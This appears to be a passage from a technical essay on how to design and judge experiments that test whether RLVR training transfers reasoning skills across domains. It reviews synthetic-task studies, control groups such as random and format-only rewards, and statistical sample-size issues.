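In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters, about a fortieth the size of Qwen3-4B-Base. Each model learned only from 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A program generates each problem by building a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and describing it as a story about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. The number of arithmetic operations sets the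 difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer are right, so a lucky guess at the answer doesn't count. The models also learned the solution format in pretraining, which leaves little room for the formatting gains that complicate other studies.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems that pretraining had covered, so the model became more reliable without solving anything new. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. When the training problems were much easier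 or much harder than those with 11 to 14 operations, the reward stopped rising.

These runs differed only in their training problems, so the extra gain from the middle range can't be a general effect of running GRPO. But all the problems were the same kind of arithmetic.

Other experiments changed the story instead of the difficulty. Pretraining consisted almost entirely of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems. The researchers varied that share, the length of the school problems and how many of them appeared in reinforcement learning:

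| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | None or 1% | Minimal transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| None or 0.1%, with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 50% | Strong results, even at 20 operations |

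The paper's main conclusion, that about 1% exposure in pretraining is enough for reinforcement learning to generalize to a new context, comes from the last two rows. In those runs, half of the reinforcement-learning problems were school problems, so the model was training on the target domain. The runs with no school problems in reinforcement learning are the real tests of transfer, and their results are less encouraging. Training on zoo problems improved performance on school problems if the model had seen long school problems in pretraining, even when these made up only 0.1% of the data. Performance barely improved if the model had seen only two-operation school problems, even though these made up 1%.

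The successful case looks like elicitation, since pretraining had included school problems as long as those in the test. In the other case, the model would have had to take the long chains of reasoning it knew from zoo problems and apply them to school problems, and training on zoo problems alone did not teach it to do that.

The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how well pretraining covered the material. In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of pretraining problems with 7 to 10 operations, then always ran reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. The gain was largest when problems with 7 to 10 operations made up a modest share of pretraining, such as 20%, and smaller when pretraining had covered them thoroughly. A flat transfer score can therefore mean that pretraining covered too little of the target domain for reinforcement learning to build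 on, or that it covered so much that little was left to gain.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue point to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses narrower data, as a possible reason why Qwen models respond to RLVR so much better than Llama models. They cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning became comparable to stronger Qwen models after reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, some of the difference that researchers attribute to model family comes from training data.

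### Learning to combine invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and invented a task for it. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes a letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. Suppose the model has to work out func_15(func_16("hello")). The inner function gives "helo", and the outer one gives «h»«e»«l»«o». In the opposite order, the brackets separate the two l's, so func_16 removes nothing and the answer has five bracketed letters.

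The model can't guess from a name like func_16 what the function does, so it learns this in the first stage of training. The researchers showed Llama the code of one function at a time, collected its correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples.

In the second stage, the model saw only function names, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. One version trained on single functions (Level 1), another on pairs such as the one above (Level 2), and a third on a mixture. The researchers tested all three on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

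The version trained on single functions reached about 90% on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. The versions trained with pairs also improved on longer combinations, from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly trained a model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, and its accuracy on three functions rose by less than one point.

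To test transfer to another task, Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers first taught some models the basic skills of Countdown, again by imitation. None had any reinforcement learning on Countdown. These are the approximate results on problems with three numbers:

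| Basic skills taught | Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strings and Countdown | None | 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |

The second row makes this a much better experiment than comparing scores before and after training, because that model was also trained with reinforcement learning on strings, with the same reward, and gained 3 points. The extra 15 points came from including pairs of functions. On problems with four numbers, the model trained with pairs reached about 6%, while the others were close to zero.

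Several of the usual confounds are also weak here. Random rewards did little for Llama models in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues made only one update from each batch of answers, so the clipping bias could not arise. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the string training contained no answers to Countdown puzzles.

### What the condition for transfer means

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine skills carries over to another task if the model already has that task's basic skills. Their evidence for this condition is the last row of the table, but that result has another possible explanation. Llama could already add and subtract before the experiment. Answers to the string task must be in JSON, while Countdown answers must go between a pair of tags, so a model trained heavily on the string task may have lost the habit of answering Countdown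 questions in the required format. In their conclusion, the researchers say that having the basic skills is enough for this kind of learning, but they don't claim that it is strictly necessary.

Combining functions may also not have been a new skill for Llama, which had read a great deal of code before the experiment, and code often contains functions inside functions. The first stage then gave it over 100,000 examples with one function each. After this stage, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely, according to the researchers' classification of errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on pairs eliminated that error. This training may have taught the model to combine functions, or it may have restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Showing the original Llama model the functions' code and asking it to combine them would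 help distinguish between these explanations.

Pass@k doesn't settle whether training added a new skill or strengthened a very rare one. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, which Yuan and colleagues take as clear evidence of a new skill. But a model that used the right method once in 10,000 attempts would show it in only about 10% of sets of 1,024, so a test of that size can easily miss a very rare skill.

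On Countdown, the model without reinforcement learning already solved 17% of three-number problems, so it could combine operations to some extent. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Yuan and colleagues say the model had never trained *with reinforcement learning* on combined problems in the target task. In the earlier preprint, they said it had never trained on them at all, which is hard to support for a model with Llama's pretraining.

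A model may also score higher on longer problems simply because it has learned to keep going. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by recording the structure of each Countdown solution. For example, the expression (a + b) × (c − d) has two balanced halves, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests every step inside the one before. After reinforcement learning, models could handle both more numbers and structures that were absent from training, which suggests they were reusing parts of solutions. They learned shallow, balanced structures first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right.

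Later work disagrees about whether a model needs supervised training on combined problems before reinforcement learning can improve its results on longer combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained together problems in the arithmetic of a finite field, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. After supervised training that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five parts. Without the two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

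The difference may depend on whether the model ever succeeded during training. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model solved often enough to earn rewards. *Select and Improve* trained on chains of at least three parts. If a model has never seen parts chained together, all of its attempts may fail, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Llama's pretraining could also have given it a head start that the other model lacked. Either explanation would fit the school problems, where zoo training was not enough for a model that had seen only two-operation examples.

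*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found, in agreement with the other studies, that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Two transfer studies that both report training on mathematics may therefore not be comparable, because short exercises that each use one method could transfer much less than long problems that use several.

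### Harder, recombined and new kinds of problem

A score on "unseen problems" can hide very different kinds of generalization. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three of them with 40 programs that generate mathematics problems:

- A harder problem uses the same method on a larger case. The model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon, for example, and the test uses a figure with twelve sides.
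- A recombined problem needs two methods that the model learned separately. It might train on finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (It is x² + 1.)
- A new kind of problem defeats the method from training. The model learns to count short words by listing cases, and the test asks how many words of length n can be made from three letters when each is available only n − 1 times. Listing cases is hopeless for a general n. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout.

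After fine-tuning, Qwen models improved notably on harder problems and only a little on recombined ones. They improved little or not at all on new kinds of problems. The problems were freshly generated, but the methods come from ordinary competition mathematics, so Qwen may have already known many of them.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) addressed that weakness with DELTA, a set of programming problems. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these machines, so no model can have seen it before. They also wrote new puzzles, such as accepting only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

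On 100 of these puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed every time, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO could not help, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. Partial credit soon stopped helping, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to almost 100%.

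This is much stronger evidence of teaching than a rise on MATH-500. After at least 12,800 failed attempts, it is unlikely that training merely reinforced an existing habit, and the solutions can't have leaked. However, learning a task doesn't show that the skill transfers to others. Sun, Cao and colleagues tested transfer with other problems in DELTA, including programs that simulate a bouncing ball. They trained a model on rotating containers and rotating objects separately, then tested it with both rotating at once. Models improved on harder and recombined problems, though less as complexity grew. New kinds of problem, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly, remained the hardest.

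The two studies agree about harder problems and new kinds of problem but not about recombined ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier work found little recombination because the training never rewarded it. That can't be the whole explanation, since DELTA also taught the ball-simulation skills separately. The disagreement may depend more on what each study means by "recombined". *OMEGA* deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by using one skill after another, but func_15(func_16(x)) is that kind of problem. The transfer that Yuan and colleagues observed may therefore involve the easier kind of recombination. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses synthetic tasks that reveal which strategy a model is using, so researchers can study the strategy as well as the score.

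### From small models to large ones

Together, these experiments are good evidence that rewards from a verifier can teach a model something that transfers, at least between artificial tasks. They also show that transfer depends on, among other things, what the model already knows and whether training requires it to combine skills. We can't infer from them how large the effect is in a frontier model.

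In the zoo and school experiments, the 1% threshold was about 100 million pretraining tokens. If the share of pretraining data matters, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion tokens about a subject. If the absolute amount matters, it would need only 100 million, or 0.001% of its training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue always pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so their results fit both explanations. Larger models may also need fewer examples.

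*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran a controlled chess experiment on models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned from human games, then from generated examples of reasoning, and finally through reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models that predicted the games better after pretraining generally did better on the puzzles. Models that had seen more games also learned faster from rewards. It would be very useful to measure the same relationships for transfer between subjects, but chess puzzles are too similar to chess games for this experiment to do that.

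Another way is to make the tasks more realistic. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems with checkable answers, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. It compared training on these pairs with training on the original problems, then tested models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
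| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large at every size, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning rules out many generic explanations, but what the models learned is less clear. If a model solves each part independently with the same probability, a score of 40.3% on three parts implies about 74% on each, and 69.4% implies about 89%. Training on pairs could have produced that rise by making the model better at linking problems or more careful with each one. An experiment with invented functions can more easily separate linking errors from errors on individual problems.

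These studies are also limited in realism because every task, in both training and the transfer test, has a checkable answer. A researcher can list the functions in a string problem, but nobody has a similar list for judging whether a small firm should take over a rival.

### Models with open training data

Fully open models are a compromise because they are much larger than the models in the zoo experiments and were trained on ordinary text, but anyone can still search their training data. A researcher studying transfer could count how often the target subject appears in that data, look for long worked examples as well as basic facts, and choose test questions that have no close matches there. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are the obvious candidates, especially since only correct rewards produced a substantial gain on OLMo2.

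Searching training text is better at finding exposure than at ruling it out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text for reworded test questions. If a question had 100 copies scattered at random through the full text, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but only a 1% chance if there were a single copy. A search also depends on knowing what to look for, so it can find another version of a programming exercise but is much less likely to find the text that taught the model a general habit, such as checking an answer before giving it, when that text is spread across millions of unrelated pages.

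Researchers using open data also can't choose what the model was trained on. If training on mathematics transfers better to subjects that appear often in the data, the frequency may be the cause, or those subjects may be more like mathematics. Researchers could separate the two by adding an invented subject to an open model's training data in measured amounts, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did with school problems, and then running reinforcement learning on something else. That would test their threshold in a model also trained on ordinary text, and would take far less compute than pretraining a new model for each amount.

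## Which comparison groups does a transfer experiment need?

Open training data can reveal what a model had seen before RLVR, but not why its score rose afterwards. To find that out, researchers need to compare the main run, which trains on the source domain with correct rewards, with groups that lack one of its possible advantages. The table shows what to conclude if a group does as well as the main run on the target domain:

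| Comparison group | Conclusion if it matches the main run |
|---|---|
| Base model with its best prompt and worked examples | Prompting alone could have produced the gain |
| Training with a format-only reward | Learning to state answers properly was enough |
| Training with random rewards | The gain did not require information about correctness |
| Supervised training on the same prompts with the same compute | The gain did not require reinforcement learning |
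| Reinforcement learning on an unrelated domain | The gain did not require this source domain |
| Direct training on the target domain | The source was about as useful as the target itself |

### Giving the base model its best chance

A base model's score with one default prompt is a poor measure of what it can do, since even filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Researchers can write a list of prompts, some with worked examples from the target domain, and use a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt for each model. Choosing a prompt only for the base model would favour it. If worked examples raise the base model's programming score as much as mathematics training did, the scores don't show that the training did more than a longer prompt would.

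Researchers can also rescore the stored answers with a different program. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and a model trained from it with RLVR on mathematics, using 500 multiple-choice science questions. The gain was 30.6 points with a program that read only answers inside a box. The base model often wrote "The correct answer is B" without a box, and the gain fell to 9.8 points with a program that accepted either form. It fell to 1.0 point with a program that also recognised an option written out on its own line.

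Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when one scoring program read both answer formats, so 82% of the gain came from format. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered that share only to 79%. In a 32B pair trained with another recipe, the share was about 2%, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to tests they weren't written for, so these figures don't show how much of any published gain came from format.

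### Rewards that leave out correctness

A transfer experiment needs a format-only control, which rewards any answer in the required form, even if it already has a random-reward control. Rewarding correct answers also teaches format, because a verifier can accept only answers it can parse, whereas random rewards don't depend on format. If researchers subtract only the random-reward gain, the remainder still includes any gain from learning the format. But the format-only run doesn't isolate the effect of format completely, because on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it also made the model write more code.

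The random-reward control resembles the placebo group in a drug trial, except that random rewards still change the model's parameters. The size of this change depends partly on how often the reward is given, because GRPO gives a rare reward a larger advantage. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) therefore set the probability of their random reward, which they call a lottery, to the starting model's success rate.

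When rewards are random with a fixed probability, their frequency stays constant, while the verifier rewards the main model more often as it improves. A closer match would be to have the verifier score each group of answers and then shuffle the rewards within the group. This would keep the number of rewards the same but stop them from depending on which answers were correct.

### Changing the method or the domain

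In the supervised group, the model imitates worked solutions to the same problems. Solutions from a larger model may contain methods the smaller one never had. If the model instead imitates its own solutions that the verifier accepted, both groups have the same answer key and starting abilities, so the comparison better isolates the effect of the training method. Both groups should also use the same amount of compute, including the compute used to generate answers during RLVR.

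Published comparisons often fall short of this. Yin and colleagues trained a model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions. It scored 65.8% on MATH-500, below the base model's 71.6%. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 5.2%, compared with 29.9% for the run with a verifier. But the two runs used different collections of problems, and the imitation run made three passes through its data while the verifier run made fifteen. Zouak and colleagues found that imitation had not raised the GSM8K score, and so conclude that transfer came with reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement stage followed imitation, so the final model had also trained for longer. A matched group would have continued imitation training with as much compute as the reinforcement stage used.

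A comparison group trained with reinforcement learning on an unrelated domain shows whether the source domain matters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates statistical guarantees on performance. Training in one of its four domains improved the guarantee in another for nine of the twelve combinations. General reasoning improved whichever domain the model trained on, so a rise in general reasoning after mathematics training would be weak evidence that the mathematics itself mattered.

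Choosing an unrelated domain is difficult because findings on transfer conflict. The same paper suggests that mathematics training transfers broadly, but *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the least transferable of six domains. Researchers should probably choose the domain using a pilot run instead of intuition. The domain should have the same answer format as the source, so that both runs teach the same formatting, but should require as few of the same skills as possible. For a mathematics source, factual questions with boxed answers might work.

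A group trained directly on the target domain gives a practical ceiling for transfer. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9 points gained by training directly on chat. This comparison is most useful when training on another domain leaves the target score unchanged. If direct training doesn't raise the score either, as happened with the knowledge tests in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the unchanged score is weak evidence against transfer.

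### An earlier dispute in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had a similar dispute before RLVR existed. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a translation model with rewards for good translations and then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference. The score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with real rewards and to 30.72 with the constant reward. They suspected that training had mostly made likely words likelier. (A constant reward would be useless as a control in GRPO, because every advantage would be zero.)

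Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, answered with an experiment that used several of these comparison groups at once. They took a model trained on one collection of texts, adapted it to another, and repeated each reinforcement-learning run three times:

| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
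| Imitating its own translations | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| Real reward, simplest method | 22.62 |
| Real reward, average reward subtracted | 24.53 |
| Real reward, five samples compared | 27.08 |
| Imitating human translations (ceiling) | 29.38 |

The best method with real rewards gained 6.7 points, about three quarters of what direct supervised training gained, and the controls gained nothing. When the model trained on texts it already knew, even the best method added only about half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this explains the earlier result, since real and uninformative rewards will produce similar gains if there is little left to learn.

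Their constant-reward control made translations worse with the same settings as the other runs, and gained only 0.09 points with a learning rate ten times smaller. The table shows an unchanged score, probably because they kept the best checkpoint, which was the starting one. Selecting the best checkpoint this way hides damage from training, so a transfer study should compare all its runs at the same step.

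### What 29.1 minus 21.4 leaves

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from correct rewards minus its gain from random rewards is

29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points.

Subtracting the gain under random rewards from the gain under correct rewards leaves the part that depended on the rewards being correct. This difference is not a clean estimate of what the model learned from the verifier, partly because the two effects may overlap. Suppose, on an invented test of 100 questions, that training with random rewards would add 20 correct answers, and that a method learned from the verifier would by itself add 25, including 15 of the same 20. Training with correct rewards then gains 30 points. Subtracting the control's 20 leaves 10, although the method alone would add 25.

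The remainder also depends on when training stops and which control the researchers use. The table uses the figures from Shao and colleagues and an earlier set that Lambert published in his essay for Interconnects:

| Figures | Correct minus random | Correct minus format |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, step 150 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| Paper, step 300 | 7.7 | 15.3 |
| Essay, May 2025 | 8.8 | 4.8 |

The stricter control is the format run at step 150 and the random run at step 300. Reporting only one of these differences could make the verifier's contribution look two or three times larger or smaller.

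Random-reward runs also vary widely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards on a fixed set of answers. The checkpoint started at 13.5% on generated arithmetic problems. The best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. A team that ran this control once would most likely have subtracted almost nothing, but it could have subtracted 66 points. Ordinary controls generate new answers as they train, so their spread may differ.

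Sometimes the control damages the model. Chen and colleagues note that studies of random rewards conflict, and that reasoning got worse in some of them. The lottery experiment is an extreme case, in which Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" always earned some reward, even without a proof, while "underivable" earned more, but only if a checker accepted the model's list of everything that does follow. In the control, the lottery replaced the checker.

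The experiment measured how often the models answered "underivable" when that was right. In one set of runs, models trained with the checker ended at 20% to 47%, and models trained with the lottery ended at 0% to 0.2%. The gap is about 20 points or more, even though the rate also fell in the checker runs. When a control ends below the base model, researchers should report the main run's difference from both, because its difference from the control includes harm that the real reward avoided as well as anything the model learned from it.

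Deliberately wrong labels are no safer as a control. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on its own wrong answers earned much higher rewards than one trained on clean data, because it already favoured those answers. Its outputs became less varied and its accuracy suffered. However, Shao and colleagues found that incorrect rewards helped.

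### Subtracting in both domains

A transfer study has to subtract the control in the source and target domains alike. In this invented example, a model trains on mathematics, and the target is programming:

| Rewards | Mathematics gain | Programming gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 6 |
| Random | 12 | 5 |
| Difference | 8 | 1 |

Compared with the base model alone, a gain of 6 points in programming and 20 in mathematics looks like 30% transfer. Subtracting the random-reward control's gains of 5 and 12 points leaves 1 point in programming and 8 in mathematics, or 12.5%. A second control run might easily have gained 3 or 7 points in programming, which would make the difference 3 or −1, so this experiment couldn't establish any transfer that depends on correct rewards. It couldn't rule out such transfer either, because what the model learned from correct rewards may overlap with what random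 rewards brought out.

Judging transfer requires both columns. If correct and random rewards had produced the same gain in mathematics, we would have no evidence that the model had learned anything transferable from the verifier's rewards, and a small difference in programming would more likely be noise.

### Varying prompts and rewards separately

A mathematics run with correct rewards and a games run with random rewards differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing them can't show which one mattered. Each set of prompts needs its own random-reward control. The effect specific to mathematics is then

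(mathematics, correct − mathematics, random) − (games, correct − games, random).

Prompts can affect the results of training even when the rewards contain no information. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards, 32 times with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and 32 times without it. Before training, the checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems. With the instruction, some runs improved greatly, and the best ended at 68.5%. Without it, no run scored above 23% at any point. A random-reward run on games therefore can't replace one on mathematics.

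The effect of a reward can also depend on the prompts. In the crossed design by Yin and colleagues, replacing the verifier with a reward model raised AlpacaEval 2 scores almost three times as much with web prompts as with mathematics prompts.

### Which base models to use

A result from one model family may reflect a habit that only those models have, such as Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason in code. If training with correct rewards beats training with random ones on the target task in two families with different pretraining, such a habit is a much less likely explanation.

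The model also has to be able to learn from the source task. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, even training with correct rewards on generated arithmetic did not raise Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score above the best of 16 attempts it made before training. When a model learns that little from the source task, an unchanged target score provides almost no evidence about transfer.

Mao and colleagues found three stages in the training of OLMo-2. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Later, correct rewards worked well and random ones stayed weak. Once mid-training began, some random-reward runs also made large gains. The middle stage suits a transfer experiment best because correct rewards produce a gain that random rewards mostly don't. Researchers can't tell a model's stage from its starting score, since two checkpoints that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55%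 in their best runs with correct rewards.

Random rewards can therefore improve OLMo models, although Shao and colleagues found little effect on the two they tested. Both results could be right, since most runs with random rewards gain little and the two teams used different problems. Researchers should measure the gain from random rewards on each checkpoint they use instead of inferring it from the model family.

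The newer Olmo 3 has the advantage of open training data. Its developers have already trained the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following, chat and a mixture of these (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They removed prompts that overlapped with the model's earlier training data, though reworded duplicates can survive such filters. These runs could serve as the source, unrelated-domain and ceiling groups in several transfer experiments, so researchers would mainly need to add the random and format controls.

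Qwen models are still useful as a hard test. They often improve when trained with random rewards, so a method that beats a random-reward control on them is more convincing than one that beats only the base model.

### What the full design costs

Even with this many runs, the experiment could take less compute than training one published model. The main run and the five trained comparison groups, each repeated three times in two model families, make 36 runs. Yin and colleagues' runs on a 4B model each took 2.6 to 3.4 hours on eight GPUs, or 21 to 27 GPU-hours. At that rate, 36 runs would take about 750 to 980 GPU-hours, not counting testing. Yin and colleagues put the training of General-Reasoner-4B, a published model of the same size, at about 1,500 GPU-hours.

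A team with less compute could add the groups in order of how much each rules out per run:

1. Better prompts and a second scoring program come first because they need no training at all.
2. Random rewards test every explanation in which correctness plays no part, including clipping and longer training.
3. A format-only reward covers what random rewards miss, but a team can skip it if rescoring shows that the answer format hardly changed.
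4. An unrelated domain shows whether the gain is specific to the source. This matters only if correct rewards have already beaten random ones.
5. Direct training on the target rules out little when the target score rises, but it should move up to second place when the score stays flat.
6. Supervised training comes last because it shows whether the gain required reinforcement learning, not whether a skill transferred.

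The smallest version worth running compares correct and random rewards in two model families, with three runs per reward in each family. That makes 12 runs, or about 250 to 330 GPU-hours at the same rate. A developer of a much larger model could save more compute by stopping the control run early, but would then have to compare it with the main run at the same step, because the gap between them can change as training continues.

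## Which tests, graders and sample sizes does it need?

Good comparison groups are of little use if the test has too few questions to show a difference or if its graders reward style. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for measuring gains from RLVR in the 2026 revision of their paper. It addresses most of the problems with tests that have answer keys, but it isn't enough for a transfer experiment.

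### The minimum standard

The standard asks researchers to do the following:

- Give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts, and plot the accuracy of both against k. The plot shows whether training raised accuracy at every k or only at one convenient value. Researchers also repeat the measurement with at least three random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and report the spread.
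- Report how many questions each model left blank, how accurate both were on the questions they both attempted, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. If an LLM judge does the grading, run the stress test described earlier.
- Screen every benchmark for contamination, by searching the training data where possible and by running the partial-prompt probe at several lengths. At least one benchmark must show no sign of memorisation. Those that do show it count as tests of memory.

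The standard is easy to meet because a team can do nearly all of this with existing models. But it doesn't specify whether the three seeds must be three training runs, so a team that trained one model and tested it three times could claim to have complied.

For transfer, the standard also lacks a random-reward control, so a study could meet every requirement and still report a gain that random rewards would have produced. It doesn't measure the distance between domains, so going from algebra to geometry or to contract law would count equally as transfer. It also doesn't require people to grade open-ended work, even though the stress test can't detect a judge's consistent bias.

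### When unseen questions are not enough

Researchers usually test generalisation on questions held back from training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked what this proves by training one model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, then testing both on the test set. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | RLVR on the training set | RLVR on the test set |
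|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

They express the gap as a share of the score of the model trained on the test set. Across these benchmarks and two model sizes, it ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. When the models learned by imitation instead, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%. (The HeadQA figures for imitation are doubtful, because the scores after training on the test set match the untrained models' scores to two decimal places.)

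Chen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with a near-zero gap can't test generalisation, since even practising on the test questions brings no advantage. However, a model that had mastered the subject would also show no gap. RLVR feedback also indicates only whether an answer was right, so it offers a model much less to memorise than imitation does. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that even an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap therefore can't show what a model learned, but it does show that a good score on a benchmark's own held-out questions is poor evidence of transfer.

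A harder test uses problems that are progressively less similar to the training problems. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with similar meanings, as measured by text embeddings, and tested them on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model followed the same pattern. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the steady decline is more convincing than the loss on the farthest set. Embeddings measure similarity of text, though, and two problems can have the same solution method without sharing any vocabulary.

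They also rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a rule contrary to ordinary mathematics, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on a standard set and 41.2% on the rewritten problems, where it often went wrong by ignoring the new rule. The test is useful because a model can't pass it by recalling a familiar solution. But they didn't report the untrained model's score on the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether training made the model better or worse at following an unfamiliar rule.

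### How many questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to calculate how far a score is likely to be from the model's true ability. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 30 AIME problems has a standard error of 9.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 problems. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which is about 18 points for the AIME score and 3.5 points for the 500-problem score.

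Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard error formula underestimates uncertainty on small tests. A model that solved all 30 AIME problems would get a standard error of zero, although it would surely miss some problems in another year. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Many papers try to fix a small test by sampling many answers to each question. This removes the luck in the answers but leaves the luck in the choice of questions. With K answers to each question,

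variance of the score = (V + S / K) / n

where V measures how much difficulty varies between questions, and S measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary. In an example from Miller, difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, which makes V 1/12 and S 1/6. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer each and 5.4 points with 32. Even with unlimited answers it would be 5.3, and only more questions could reduce it further.

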